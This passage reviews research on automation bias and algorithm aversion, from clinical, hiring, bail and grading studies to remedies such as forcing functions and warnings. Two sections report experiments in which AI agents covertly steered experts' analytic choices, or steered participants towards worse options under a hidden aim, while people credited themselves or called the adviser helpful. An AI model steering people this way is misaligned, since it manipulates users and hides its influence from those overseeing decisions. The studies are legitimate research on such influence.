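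Evidence from real consultations is scarcer, and one trial found no sign of deference. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared the clinical notes of specialists who had a chatbot's assessment of the patient with those of specialists who did not. If doctors had been copying the assessments, a statistical classifier should have been able to tell the two sets of notes apart. It did little better than chance, and the notes did not differ significantly in history-taking, examination, diagnosis, test ordering or treatment plans. This makes wholesale copying unlikely in that setting, but it is weaker evidence about what the doctors did when the chatbot was wrong, because a few bad decisions would hardly change the notes overall.

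### Following an agent where neither option is wrong

Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) describes a trial of whether experts who hand work to an AI agent still make the important choices themselves, as organisations commonly assume. Anthropic develops the Claude models, so it was studying its own product.

*Who's Aligned to Whom?*, by Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, describes a study in which 50 specialists in causal inference, the statistical study of what causes what, analysed data for a fictional farming cooperative that subsidised an advisory service for farms. Each analyst worked with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, for about an hour, estimated how much the service had raised productivity, and recommended either extending it to every farm or closing it.

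The analysis involved four choices, which Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, lists along with the final recommendation:

- whether to measure crop yield per hectare or yield relative to operating cost
- whether to adjust for differences in the farms' levels of productivity, or to compare how productivity changed over time in farms with and without the service
- whether to assess the whole membership or only the enrolled farms
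- whether to give each farm equal weight or to weight farms by production

A competent analyst could defend either option in each case. For every analyst and every choice, a coin flip decided which option the agent would favour, and the analysts did not know about the coin flips. KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026) reports that the agent's hidden instructions were to argue for that option honestly, never to falsify data, and to change its position if the data clearly contradicted it.

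The analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. When an analyst had already taken a side before the agent disagreed, the analyst switched in 60% of cases. In 77% of decisions, though, the agent stated its preference before the analyst did. In 39% of decisions, the analysts neither took a position nor asked about alternatives.

When Herdağdelen and colleagues asked the analysts to justify their choices, 77% repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, in some cases almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. 52% rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. The analysts may have been answering in good faith, since a person can fairly give an argument she finds convincing as her reason, and the question did not ask where the argument came from. But a manager who read these justifications could not have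 known how much of the analysis the agent had determined.

The 86% is a rate of deference rather than error, because both options were defensible. An analyst with no strong view who accepts a sound argument for a reasonable method has not made a mistake. The trial also doesn't show whether the same people would have accepted a plainly unsuitable method. Working with the agent may have improved the technical quality of the analyses. IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026) reports serious flaws in 6% of the analyses done with AI and 55% of those done without, with median times of 65 minutes with AI and 90 without. Unless the analysts were randomly assigned to work with or without AI, some of that gap may reflect differences between them.

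The agent had much less direct influence on the final recommendation. A fifth coin flip determined whether it favoured extending the service or closing it, and its preference shifted the analysts' recommendations by 17 percentage points. The effect was not statistically significant (p = 0.069), meaning a difference at least this large would occur in about 7% of such trials if the agent's preference had no effect. With only 50 analysts, the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect, so the result does not show that the agent had no influence on the recommendation.

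The agent could also have influenced the recommendation through the four earlier choices. Herdağdelen and colleagues could predict 82% of the recommendations using only the options that the coin flips had assigned for those choices, compared with 61% by always guessing the more common recommendation. This would explain how an analyst could reject the agent's opinion about the service and still reach a conclusion that the agent had largely determined. However, the analysis was exploratory, and a new trial is needed to confirm the finding.

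The trial has other limits. It used one task with synthetic data, and the analysts knew the statistical methods but not the subject. Just under a third of them had two years' experience or less in data analysis. The researchers registered their plan of analysis only after 17 participants had started. The agent was also told to take a side, which most agents are not, but even without such instructions it chose the same five options in 91% of runs. Ten teams that use it could therefore reach the same conclusion and mistake their agreement for independent confirmation.

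Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment in which Sabour, Liu and colleagues gave some AI advisers the hidden aim of steering people towards a worse option. The 233 participants faced decisions such as which fitness tracker to buy or how to handle a quarrel with a friend. They rated four options, one of which was designed to be the best, before and after consulting an adviser. Compared with a neutral adviser, those with the hidden aim shifted preferences towards inferior options by up to 38 percentage points in financial decisions and 20 in emotional ones. Most participants still called these advisers helpful.

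In this study, people did move towards worse choices, which Anthropic's analysts could not do. However, the participants were rating hypothetical options, had no money at stake and lacked the analysts' expertise. One of the inferior options was a fitness tracker that did not exist, which is easier to establish than that there is a single best way to deal with a quarrel.

### Why the estimates differ

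The choice of denominator explains much of the spread, as the dermatologists' results show. Researchers also define following advice differently. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc tested whether people deferred more to an algorithm than to an expert. *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (2026) reports an over-reliance figure of 27.4% for one reasoning model, but this is based on whether physicians trusted the model's incorrect outputs, not whether they acted on them.

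The results also depend on when people see the AI's advice. The pathologists and dermatologists recorded their own judgement before they saw the AI's, while the radiologists in the mammography experiment saw the suggestion together with the image. Research described in Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* found that clinicians deferred more to an AI when they saw its recommendation before forming a view. Recording their own judgement first may be one reason for the low rate among the pathologists.

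Expertise gives some protection, but perhaps only when the error is one an expert can recognise. The most experienced radiologists rejected more wrong suggestions because they could see that the image did not fit. IT之家 reports that in Anthropic's trial, neither research experience nor self-rated expertise reliably reduced the agent's influence. An expert cannot detect an error in a choice between two sound methods. With 50 participants, the trial was also likely to miss a modest benefit of experience, so it is weak evidence that experience makes no difference.

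However, people can follow wrong advice even when they are able to check it. Skitka's students had gauges that they knew to be reliable, yet they followed most of the wrong instructions. The rate of following wrong advice may be high even in experiments that allow checking, if participants are busy or see no reason to check.

Most of these experiments contain far more wrong advice than a good system would give. Wrong advice made up half of the predictions about faces and half of the recommendations to one group of physicians in Pakistan. Researchers include so many errors because they would otherwise need thousands of cases to observe a few dozen. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports that the AI's prediction was wrong in 120 of 5,264 readings (2.3%) in a trial of AI-assisted lung pathology. People may become wary if they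 see many errors and stop checking if they rarely see one. The rate at which people follow wrong advice in experiments could be too high or too low for a hospital using such a system.

The number of people harmed depends on how often the AI is wrong and how often people follow its wrong advice. Suppose a hospital makes 10,000 readings a year with an AI that is wrong in 2.3% of them, and its pathologists would have judged all 230 of those cases correctly on their own. If they follow the wrong advice 35% of the time, about 80 patients receive a wrong diagnosis because of the AI, compared with about 150 if they follow it 65% of the time. If the AI were wrong in 10% of readings, even pathologists who followed only 20% of its wrong advice would misdiagnose 200 patients.

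## How often do people reject automated advice that is right?

Experiments have found very different rates of rejecting correct advice, partly because they count different cases. The rate was 24% in the experiment on computer-generated faces and about 70% in Schemmer and colleagues' experiment on hotel reviews.

Neither rate shows why people reject good advice. They may distrust machines, which is called algorithm aversion, or they may prefer their own judgement no matter who gives the advice. An organisation needs to know which, because hearing the same advice from a colleague might persuade only the staff who distrust machines.

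### People who have seen an algorithm make mistakes

The best-known evidence of aversion is in Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey's *Algorithm Aversion* (2015). In the first of its five studies, 361 people acted as admissions officers, using application files to predict how well business students had done. One group first saw 15 forecasts from a statistical model along with the true results, a second made 15 forecasts of their own and saw the results, a third did both, and a control group did neither. Everyone then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine a bonus of up to $10.

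About 64% of the people who had not seen the model's results chose the model, compared with 23% of those who had seen its forecasts alongside their own. Yet in the three studies that used this task, people's errors were 15–29% larger than the model's. Across all five studies, 610 of the 741 people who saw both sets of forecasts saw the model do better.

In another task, participants ranked American states by their number of airline passengers. People's errors were nearly twice as large as the model's, but seeing the model's results still made participants less likely to choose it. Seeing a person's larger errors did not make them significantly less likely to choose the person. Dietvorst and colleagues concluded that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a human after the same mistake. The effect also appeared when the human forecaster was a stranger, so pride in one's own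 forecasts cannot fully explain it.

Participants in these studies had to choose one forecaster for all the paid forecasts and could not combine the two, so their choice was more like deciding whether to adopt an algorithm than deciding how much to rely on it. A follow-up by the same researchers, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, found that people were much more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly. Some of the resistance may therefore be to giving up control.

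### The same advice from an algorithm or a person

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, seemed to reach the opposite conclusion. They gave people identical advice and changed only the description of its source. In one experiment, 202 people guessed a person's weight from a photograph, saw an estimate of 163 pounds (the true weight was 164), and could then revise their guess. Some read that an algorithm had produced the estimate, and others that it was the average guess of earlier participants. Both descriptions were true, because the algorithm averaged those guesses.

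The table gives the average weight on advice in this experiment and two others.

| What people estimated | Advice described as human | Advice described as an algorithm's |
|---|---|---|
| A person's weight | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| A song's position in the charts | 0.21 | 0.37 |
| How attractive one person would find another | 0.26 | 0.38 |

People gave the algorithm's advice more weight than the human advice every time, even on romantic attraction. Logg and colleagues also asked 119 researchers to predict the result of the attraction experiment, and on average the researchers expected people to prefer the human advice.

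The two sets of findings are compatible. Participants in the photograph experiment had not seen the algorithm make a mistake, and most of Dietvorst's participants who had not seen the model's results also preferred the model. Dietvorst's participants also usually chose between the algorithm and themselves, while most of Logg's compared advice from two outside sources. When Logg and colleagues made people choose between an algorithm's estimate and their own, the preference for the algorithm weakened.

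National security experts who regularly made forecasts gave less weight to algorithmic advice than lay people did, and were less accurate as a result. This may be the paper's most important result for organisations, because their reviewers are more likely to resemble the experts.

People can prefer a machine's advice to a person's and still rely too little on both. Even those who preferred the algorithm moved less than halfway towards its estimate of 163 pounds, which was the average of 415 people's guesses and almost exactly right.

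### What the combined studies show

In *AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025), Qin and colleagues combined 442 results from 163 studies with 82,078 participants. They propose that people prefer AI to a human only if they think AI is more capable at the task and see no need for the decision to be tailored to an individual.

In the combined results, people preferred AI by an average of d = 0.27 where both conditions held, and preferred humans by an average of d = 0.50 elsewhere. Here, d is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual responses vary. If ratings follow a bell curve, a d of 0.50 means that a randomly chosen rating of the human would be higher than a randomly chosen rating of the AI about 64% of the time.

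This helps to explain the laboratory dispute. Seeing a model make errors lowers people's opinion of its ability, and guessing a weight from a photograph needs no knowledge of the person's circumstances. The attraction experiment fits less well, since it concerned one person's taste in partners and people still relied more on the algorithm. Part of the result is almost true by definition, because people can be expected to favour AI more where they think it is more capable. The second condition is more informative, because a hospital could convince its doctors that a program is accurate and still meet resistance if they believe that each patient needs individual treatment.

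Qin and colleagues found that the preference for AI was stronger in people's attitudes than in their behaviour. A staff survey may therefore overstate how willing people will be to accept a system in use.

Aversion also seems to be fading. *Not all AI is created equal* (2025), a meta-analysis by Zehnle and colleagues, covers 440 results from two decades of experiments on consumers. On average, people responded somewhat less favourably to AI (d = −0.21), but the difference approached zero in the most recent years, especially for judgements of competence and performance. It was also smaller in more realistic studies. Older laboratory experiments may therefore exaggerate how much people resist AI today.

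The two meta-analyses have conflicting results for robots. Qin and colleagues found a stronger preference for AI when it took the form of a physical robot, whereas Zehnle and colleagues found that people responded most negatively to robots. This may be because Zehnle and colleagues included only studies of consumers.

Neither analysis measures how often people reject correct advice. A reviewer with no preference between machines and people would score zero on aversion but could still ignore half of the correct advice from either.

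### Good advice that goes unused

Zonca, Giampino and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making*, measured how much accuracy people lose by discounting good advice. In two experiments, 89 participants watched dots move across a screen for half a second, estimated their direction and stated how confident they were. They then saw an artificial adviser's estimate and its stated confidence, gave a final answer and learned the correct one. Each participant completed 54 rounds with each of seven advisers. For every round, a statistical model calculated the best final answer someone could have given with the same information.

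In the first experiment, advice raised the share of accurate answers from 42% to 51%. Participants gave the advice an average weight of 0.36, but a weight of about 0.5 would have been appropriate because the advisers were on average about as accurate as the participants.

People wasted the most potential accuracy when the advice was best. One adviser was 20 percentage points more accurate than the participant. With its help, participants improved by 16 points, but they remained 6 points below the adviser and 12 below the best result they could have achieved by combining its answers with their own. With an adviser less accurate than themselves, they came within about one point of the best result.

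Participants made these errors even though they knew that the best adviser was more accurate than they were, although they underestimated the difference. The same errors persisted in the second experiment, when Zonca and colleagues showed participants figures for their own accuracy and the adviser's in advance. The University of Milano-Bicocca's *AI gives us access to plenty of advice* (2026) compares the mistake to accepting that an adviser knows more on average, "but not in this particular case".

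Participants also gave too much weight to advisers that reported high confidence, whether or not those advisers were more accurate. People could therefore accept advice from a system that displays inflated confidence scores and reject advice from a more accurate system that displays lower ones.

The experiments had no human adviser for comparison, so they cannot show whether people discounted the advice because it came from a machine. But people gave the advice an average weight of 0.36, close to what they usually give advice from other people, so ordinary reluctance to change their minds could explain most of the loss.

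### Radiologists who gained nothing from a better AI

Professionals can take an AI's advice into account and still gain nothing from it. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, 2026) asked 227 radiologists to estimate the probability of various chest conditions from the X-rays of 324 past patients. The radiologists saw some X-rays alone, some with an AI's predictions, some with the patient's clinical history, and some with both. Many of these conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers measured accuracy against the combined opinion of five experienced chest specialists.

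The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. When they saw its predictions, the average distance between their estimates and the AI's fell by 18%, so they gave it some weight. Yet their accuracy did not improve significantly on average. Payments for accuracy made no significant difference either. The clinical history, which the AI did not use, reduced their errors by 4%. The radiologists therefore had useful information that the AI lacked, and someone who combined the two sources perfectly would have outperformed 86% of them.

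To find out what went wrong, Agarwal and colleagues compared estimates that the same radiologist made for the same patient with and without the AI. They worked in odds, meaning the probability that a condition is present divided by the probability that it is absent, and fitted an equation of this form:

log(final odds) = d × log(own odds) + b × log(strength of the AI's evidence)

Here b and d are weights, and this d is unrelated to the d in the meta-analyses. The strength of the AI's evidence is how many times more likely its prediction would be if the patient had the condition than if the patient did not. Someone who combined the evidence correctly would have b and d both equal to 1, and would count only what the AI added to what they already knew. The radiologists gave their own view a weight of 0.88 and the AI a weight of 0.26.

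Suppose a radiologist puts the chance of pneumonia at 20%, which is odds of 1 to 4. The AI then makes a prediction that is six times as likely if the patient has pneumonia as if the patient doesn't, and it reflects only evidence she hasn't already taken into account. She should raise her odds to 6 to 4, or 60%, but with the weights that Agarwal and colleagues estimated, she would raise her estimate only to 32%.

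Giving the AI too little weight reduces the benefit of its advice, but this alone cannot explain why some estimates got worse, because the radiologist would still move in the right direction. Those estimates got worse because radiologists also treated the AI's prediction as independent of what they had already seen. The prediction was based on the same X-ray, so much of the AI's evidence was not new.

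Suppose a condition affects 10% of patients. A radiologist notices a shadow and puts the chance of disease at 50%, and the AI then puts it at 30%. If she treats the AI's 30% as further evidence of disease because it is above the usual 10%, the estimated weights raise her estimate to 59%. But if the AI usually gives about 60% for images with a shadow like this one, its 30% suggests that this shadow is less worrying than it looks, and she should lower her estimate.

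Agarwal and colleagues calculated that ignoring the overlap would move radiologists in the wrong direction in 22.5% of assessments, and the AI's help did make them less accurate in those cases. It made them more accurate in the 25.1% where they would move in the right direction without going too far. In the remaining half, where the theory gave no clear prediction, accuracy fell slightly. The gains and losses almost cancelled out, so average accuracy hardly changed.

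Telling these radiologists to trust the AI more would therefore correct only one of their mistakes, and it would make them move further when they move in the wrong direction. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless training can correct both mistakes, most cases should go either to the AI alone or to a radiologist alone.

That conclusion depends on how well radiologists can learn. Those in the study saw 50 example cases with the AI's output before they started, far less experience than a year of daily use would give them. The AI's effect also varied among them, with 48% becoming more accurate with its help.

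### Teachers who corrected an AI less than a colleague

If experts disliked machine judgement in itself, they should correct a machine's mistakes more readily than a colleague's. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) tested this with 1,339 teachers in Greece in *Why do experts miss AI’s errors?* Each teacher saw a student's exercise, a list showing which of its five answers were correct, and a proposed mark of 5 out of 10. The fair mark was 8 in one version, which had four correct answers, and 2 in the other, which had only one. The researchers told some teachers that a colleague had proposed the mark and others that an AI had.

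When the proposed mark was too low, teachers corrected it less if they thought it came from an AI. Their own marks were then 1.58 points away from the fair mark on average, compared with 1.38 when they thought a colleague had proposed it. The difference is about 14%, or 22% after adjusting for the teachers' characteristics and where they worked. When the proposed mark was too generous, whether teachers thought it came from an AI or a colleague made no significant difference.

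Every proposed mark was wrong, so the experiment cannot show how often teachers would reject a right one. It does show that disapproving of AI does not necessarily mean overruling it. The teachers' average willingness to let AI grade was −1.03 on a scale from −5 to 5, yet they let its harsh marks stand more than a colleague's.

Goulas and colleagues suggest that a strict AI seems more competent. The evidence for this is weak, because teachers answered the questions about competence after giving their marks, and in both versions they rated the AI's ability below a colleague's.

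### Overrides in real organisations

Most laboratory participants know no more about a case than the algorithm does, but a manager or a judge may know much more. To find out whether managers and judges are right to override the algorithm, researchers have to compare the results with what would have happened if they had followed its advice. This is often difficult because researchers can see only the outcome of the decision that was made, a problem known as selective labels.

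In *Discretion in Hiring*, Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018) studied 15 firms that introduced a test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs. The test rated applicants green, yellow or red, and managers could still hire whomever they liked. Employees hired afterwards stayed about 15% longer. But managers who more often chose lower-rated applicants over higher-rated ones hired people who left sooner, even when their applicants were similar. If those managers had been acting on good private information, their exceptions should have produced better hires.

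Green applicants whom managers passed over but who were hired later stayed roughly 8% longer than the yellow applicants whom managers had hired ahead of them. The researchers had output data for some of the workers and found no sign that managers were accepting shorter stays in return for higher productivity, which could have justified their choices.

In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang compared bail judges' overrides with the recommendations of an algorithm that predicted pretrial misconduct. 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most of their overrides were no better than random. Overrides did harm on average, but the other 10% of judges outperformed the algorithm. These judges seemed to use more relevant information that the algorithm lacked, and they were less likely to overreact to striking events.

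Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020) ran a field experiment at a car-parts retailer whose merchants could override a data-driven tool for deciding what to stock. The merchants' overrides reduced profitability by 5.77% overall. They reduced it for older products but increased it for products whose sales were still growing, where the tool had less history to learn from.

These results are strong evidence that staff often override good advice, because they come from decisions with real consequences. But they don't justify forbidding overrides, as a case from child welfare shows.

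In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, hotline staff use a computer-generated risk score to help decide which reports of possible child abuse or neglect to investigate. A technical fault made the system calculate some scores from incorrect data. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, compared the scores staff saw with the scores the system should have shown. Staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even when an override needed a supervisor's approval.

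The staff's decisions had changed after the county introduced the tool, so they had not simply ignored it. They could hear the caller's account and look up the family's records, which gave them a way to notice when a score did not fit. The study does not show whether each override was best for the child, because "wrong" here means only that the score differed from the one the tool would have given with correct data. But if the county had acted on the scores automatically, nobody could have overridden the faulty ones.

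### When an override adds information and when it adds noise

A reviewer can be right in most cases and still be wrong in most of her overrides. In the earlier example of 1,000 cases, the reviewer was right in 75%, but the AI was right in 190 of their 280 disagreements. If she overrode it every time they disagreed, she might remember the mistakes she caught and not realise that she had introduced more than twice as many.

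Now suppose she overrides the AI only when she has separate evidence that is right 95% of the time. The AI is right 85% of the time, so if its mistakes are unrelated to hers, she is right and the AI wrong in 14.25% of such cases, and the reverse is true in 4.25%. About 77% of her overrides are then right. If both kinds of error are equally bad, her evidence in a given case has to be more reliable than the system to justify an override. A hunch that is right 70% of the time justifies overriding a system that is right 60% of the time, but not one that is right 85% of the time.

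This helps explain the field studies. The retailer's merchants did better with growing products because the tool was weaker there. The hotline staff had strong evidence because they could compare a score with the family's history. A hiring manager who likes an applicant after a short interview usually has much weaker evidence, but may feel just as sure.

Overrides add noise when they depend on things that have little to do with the outcome. A judge who has just read about a released defendant committing a violent crime may detain the next few people who come before her, even though their risk has not changed. Two officers may treat identical applications differently because one is stricter, in which case at least one of them has not made the best decision.

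A relevant fact can mislead a reviewer too, if the system's estimate already includes it. Suppose a loan officer declines an applicant because he missed two payments last year, although the model recommends approval. If the model's estimate already includes those missed payments, she has counted them twice, as the radiologists did with the same shadow. If she instead learns that he lost his job yesterday, she has a good reason to override the model, because its estimate could not have included that.

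## Why do reviewers stop checking, and what keeps them checking?

To improve on a system's advice, a reviewer has to look at other evidence and then act on what she finds. Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, name two ways of failing to do this. In weak automation bias, a person follows the system without consulting contrary evidence that was within easy reach, as when a loan officer declines a loan on a model's advice without opening the applicant's bank statements. In strong automation bias, she has seen the contrary evidence and follows the system anyway. The loan officer might open the statements, see that the model has misread the applicant's income, and still decline the loan because the model is usually right.

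For the weak form, Jovchevski and colleagues cite an experiment by Lyell and colleagues in which 120 final-year medical students used a simulated prescribing system. In the simpler scenarios, wrong advice increased commission errors by 65.8% and omission errors by 33.3% compared with no advice, partly because students looked up less of the information that could have exposed the mistake.

Their evidence for the strong form includes a game Klingbeil and colleagues ran in 2024. Participants saw another player's record, judged whether that player would cooperate, and then decided whether to cooperate themselves. Among those who thought the other player very unlikely to cooperate, 6% cooperated without advice and 44% did so when an AI supposedly recommended it. The same recommendation from a supposed expert had no significant effect.

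Jovchevski and colleagues argue that trust is excessive whenever it goes beyond what the system can do, however unsure people are of their own judgement. They imagine a loan officer who knows that the model learned from too few gig workers, but who defers to it about a gig worker because it has generally worked well for him. Knowing about that gap gives him a reason not to defer. A sceptic could say that people who drop their own judgement are often just unsure of it, and that deferring to a better judge is sensible. A reviewer can reasonably defer on those grounds if she knows of no such weakness and the system is usually more accurate than she is.

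The distinction affects the choice of remedy, because making people look at the file does nothing for those who have already looked.

### Rare errors and divided attention

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* reports that complacency arises when other tasks compete for a person's attention. Most reviewers have such tasks, and a good system gives them little reason to put checking first.

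Suppose a lender's model makes one serious mistake in 200 cases, and an officer reviews 40 cases a day. She meets a mistake about once a week, and more than a third of her weeks contain none. If a proper check takes five minutes, she spends nearly 17 hours checking for every mistake she could find. If a new version errs once in 2,000 cases, she meets a mistake about every ten weeks. If she stops checking, she may never notice a difference, because applicants who were wrongly refused rarely come back to prove the model wrong. Crosman (2026) reports in *Another potential AI problem* that bank leaders are starting to worry about staff who miss the mistakes of models that are right most of the time.

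A 2017 review by Lyell and Coiera found automation bias even in people who had only one task, such as interpreting a heart trace, so divided attention is not the whole explanation. Experience does not guarantee attention either. In a 1998 study by Mosier and colleagues, experienced pilots were more prone to omission errors than inexperienced ones.

Extra time may help reviewers less than managers expect. In Rosbach and colleagues' pathology experiment, time pressure did not make experts give up correct estimates more often, although it made the resulting errors larger. Some workloads make checking impossible. Jovchevski and colleagues would not call the resulting errors automation bias, because the operator had no reasonable chance to verify anything. On that view, a clerk who approves several hundred debt notices a day is not negligent, and her managers should give her fewer notices.

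Rare errors also make it hard for a manager to tell who is still checking. The officer meets about 13 mistakes in a quarter. She would find about ten if she caught 80% of them and about eight if she caught 60%, a difference that could easily be due to luck. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, suggest planting known errors among the real cases. A reviewer who missed one could be given a break, a different task or retraining. With one planted error a day, the officer would meet six errors a week, and her manager could test her about 20 times a month.

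Mitchell and colleagues propose this method without testing it, and it could increase under-reliance. The officer would see errors in 3% of cases, when the model's real error rate is 0.5%, and might start to reject good advice. The lender would have to track how often she overrides correct recommendations as well as how many planted errors she catches. It would also need a reliable way to remove the planted errors before anyone acts on them.

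A cheaper method is to record how long each review takes and look for reviewers who have become faster without rejecting more. But Mitchell and colleagues warn that this is workplace surveillance, and that a measure tends to lose its value once people have a reason to game it. For example, an officer who knows her manager times her reviews can leave a file open while she answers email.

### When checking is as much work as the task

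A reviewer who has enough time may still find that checking isn't worth the effort. In simplified form, she has a reason to check only if

chance that the advice is wrong × value of catching the error > cost of the check

If one case in 200 contains an error and each check takes five minutes, checking is worthwhile for a reviewer only if catching an error is worth more than 1,000 minutes of her time. If a better screen cuts each check to 30 seconds, that threshold falls to 100 minutes.

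In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) tested this kind of reasoning in five experiments with 731 people. Participants had to find which of four exits led out of a maze, with help from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. For some participants, the AI also highlighted its route. When its answer was wrong, the route went through a wall, so anyone who traced the route could see the mistake.

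Highlighting the route made no clear difference to how often people accepted a wrong exit in small and medium mazes, but it reduced over-reliance in large mazes, which took more work to solve alone. Written directions ("left, up, right") described the same route but took effort to trace, and people who received them accepted wrong exits about as often as people with no explanation. In a small follow-up, the AI coloured the route blue from the point where it crossed the wall, and none of the 15 participants accepted a wrong exit.

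The highlighting probably did not lead people to reject much correct advice, because it also increased overall accuracy in the large mazes. But these explanations were unusually good, since people can check a route through a maze by following it. Highlighted words in a loan file show what influenced the model, but not whether its conclusion is true.

This is partly why explanations have often disappointed. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020), Bansal, Wu and colleagues asked people to judge whether reviews of beers and books were positive, or to answer the law-school admission questions mentioned earlier. About 100 people did each version of each task. On the beer reviews, people who saw the AI's recommendation and its confidence were right 89% of the time, compared with 84% for the AI alone and 82% for people alone. When people also saw an explanation of the AI's answer, the figure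 was 88%.

That stable average combined two opposite effects. On the beer reviews and the law questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, so under-reliance fell and over-reliance rose. When the AI was unsure, Bansal and colleagues also gave people the case for the second most likely answer. People then agreed with the AI less often in those cases, but their overall accuracy did not improve.

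Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest that the reviews were too easy for an explanation to save any work, and that the explanations of the law questions were too hard to follow. Explanations may also fail because they make a system look competent. In *Unveiling the hidden layer*, Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026) gave 200 people a price-classification task with or without explanations of the AI's advice. The transparency from explanations was directly associated with people switching less often from a right answer to a wrong one. But it also increased their trust in the AI's competence and made them hold it more responsible for the decision, and both of these were associated with switching more often in this way. The study found no comparable effect on how often people adopted right advice.

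The experiment assigned explanations at random but not trust or the sense of responsibility, so the evidence that those two are causes is weaker. If they are, an explanation could reduce weak automation bias by making checking easier, but encourage strong automation bias in people who find the explanation impressive.

### Deciding before seeing the advice

People who see a recommendation first tend to judge the case from that starting point, which psychologists call anchoring. One remedy is to make reviewers record their own decision before the system shows its advice. This is a cognitive forcing function, a step that interrupts quick judgement and makes a person think. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to fields such as aviation and medicine, which use checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" for the same purpose.

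*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021), the best-known test with AI advice, showed 199 people pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient with the most carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified that ingredient correctly in 75% of cases. Some participants immediately saw its suggestion and an explanation. Others used one of three forcing designs: they decided first and could then revise, waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, or saw it only if they clicked a button.

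When the AI was wrong, people with the forcing designs chose the ingredient it suggested 48% of the time, compared with 64% for people who saw the suggestion at once. They chose the right ingredient 27% of the time, compared with 8%, but people with no AI got 49% right on the same questions. Over-reliance did not differ significantly (26% against 30%) on a stricter measure that also counted which replacement people chose.

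The forcing designs did not significantly improve accuracy overall. To help explain why, the table uses the published averages to estimate how many of 100 meals people would get right if the AI were wrong about 25 of them.

| Right ingredient chosen | Advice shown at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|
| When the AI is wrong (25 meals) | 2 | 7 |
| When the AI is right (75 meals) | 54 | 50 |
| Total | 56 | 57 |

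The second row is estimated from rounded figures, but it fits Vasconcelos and colleagues' reading that the forcing designs also reduced reliance on correct predictions. People caught about five more mistakes but followed about four fewer pieces of good advice. With a more accurate AI, the same habits could make the overall result worse. If the AI were wrong about only 10 meals in 100, people would catch about two more mistakes and follow between four and five fewer pieces of good advice.

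The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment does not show that deciding first works better than a pause. All three take time. A 30-second wait adds 20 minutes to a day of 40 cases, and a full first judgement may take as long as the advice was meant to save. Participants also found the forcing designs more complex, and when the advice was wrong, they tended to do best with the designs they liked and trusted least. The benefit of forcing was larger for people who enjoy mental effort, a trait psychologists call need for cognition.

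Later results are less encouraging. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 participants in which three forcing designs failed to reduce the bias that AI recommendations introduced into psychiatric judgements of violence risk. They failed particularly among people with a low need for cognition. Requiring every reviewer to decide before seeing the AI's recommendation may therefore mainly help those who would have thought hard anyway.

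Deciding first makes a reviewer look at the case, so it is a suitable remedy for the weak form of automation bias. But she can still abandon a sound judgement afterwards. In Rosbach and colleagues' experiment, pathologists made their own estimates first, then adopted a contradictory AI prediction in 67 of 560 cases. They replaced a correct estimate with a wrong one 38 times and improved their estimate 29 times. That difference could be chance, but the results give no sign that the pathologists knew when to switch.

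### Warnings and contrary evidence

Someone who has seen the contrary evidence and still prefers the system's answer may need a more accurate idea of how often it fails. Earlier research had not clearly shown that telling people about errors protects their decisions. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, tested this again in three experiments in which participants classified images of tissue from fictitious patients with help from an AI whose errors were always in the same direction.

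In the first experiment, one group read that the AI was wrong 20% of the time and another that it was right 80% of the time. These statements are equivalent, but the one about errors did more to reduce people's tendency to follow wrong suggestions. In the second experiment, a general warning that AI can be wrong or biased made people less likely to pick up the AI's bias. The third experiment added a group that worked without AI. People who had the AI and a warning still made more errors than this group, so the warning removed only part of the harm.

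A warning can also make people reject good advice. Vicente and Matute describe studies by Kim and Song in which people who were told either an AI's error rate or its accuracy rate became less willing to accept its recommendations. A permanent banner saying that the system can make mistakes could have the same effect, because it doesn't help the loan officer decide which of her 40 cases to doubt.

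More specific warnings might avoid the problem. Jovchevski and colleagues discuss "defeaters", signals that give the reviewer a reason to doubt a particular recommendation. A rebutting defeater is evidence for a different answer, such as laboratory results that point to another disease. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt the basis of the recommendation, such as unreliable data.

Jovchevski and colleagues think rebutting defeaters are better suited to automation bias. That seems right for the weak form, in which the reviewer hasn't looked for contrary evidence, because a rebutting defeater supplies it. In the strong form, the reviewer has already seen such evidence and decided to trust the system instead, so an undercutting defeater may work better. For example, a note that the model was trained on few applicants with irregular incomes would give the loan officer a reason to trust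 the model less in this case while still trusting it in others.

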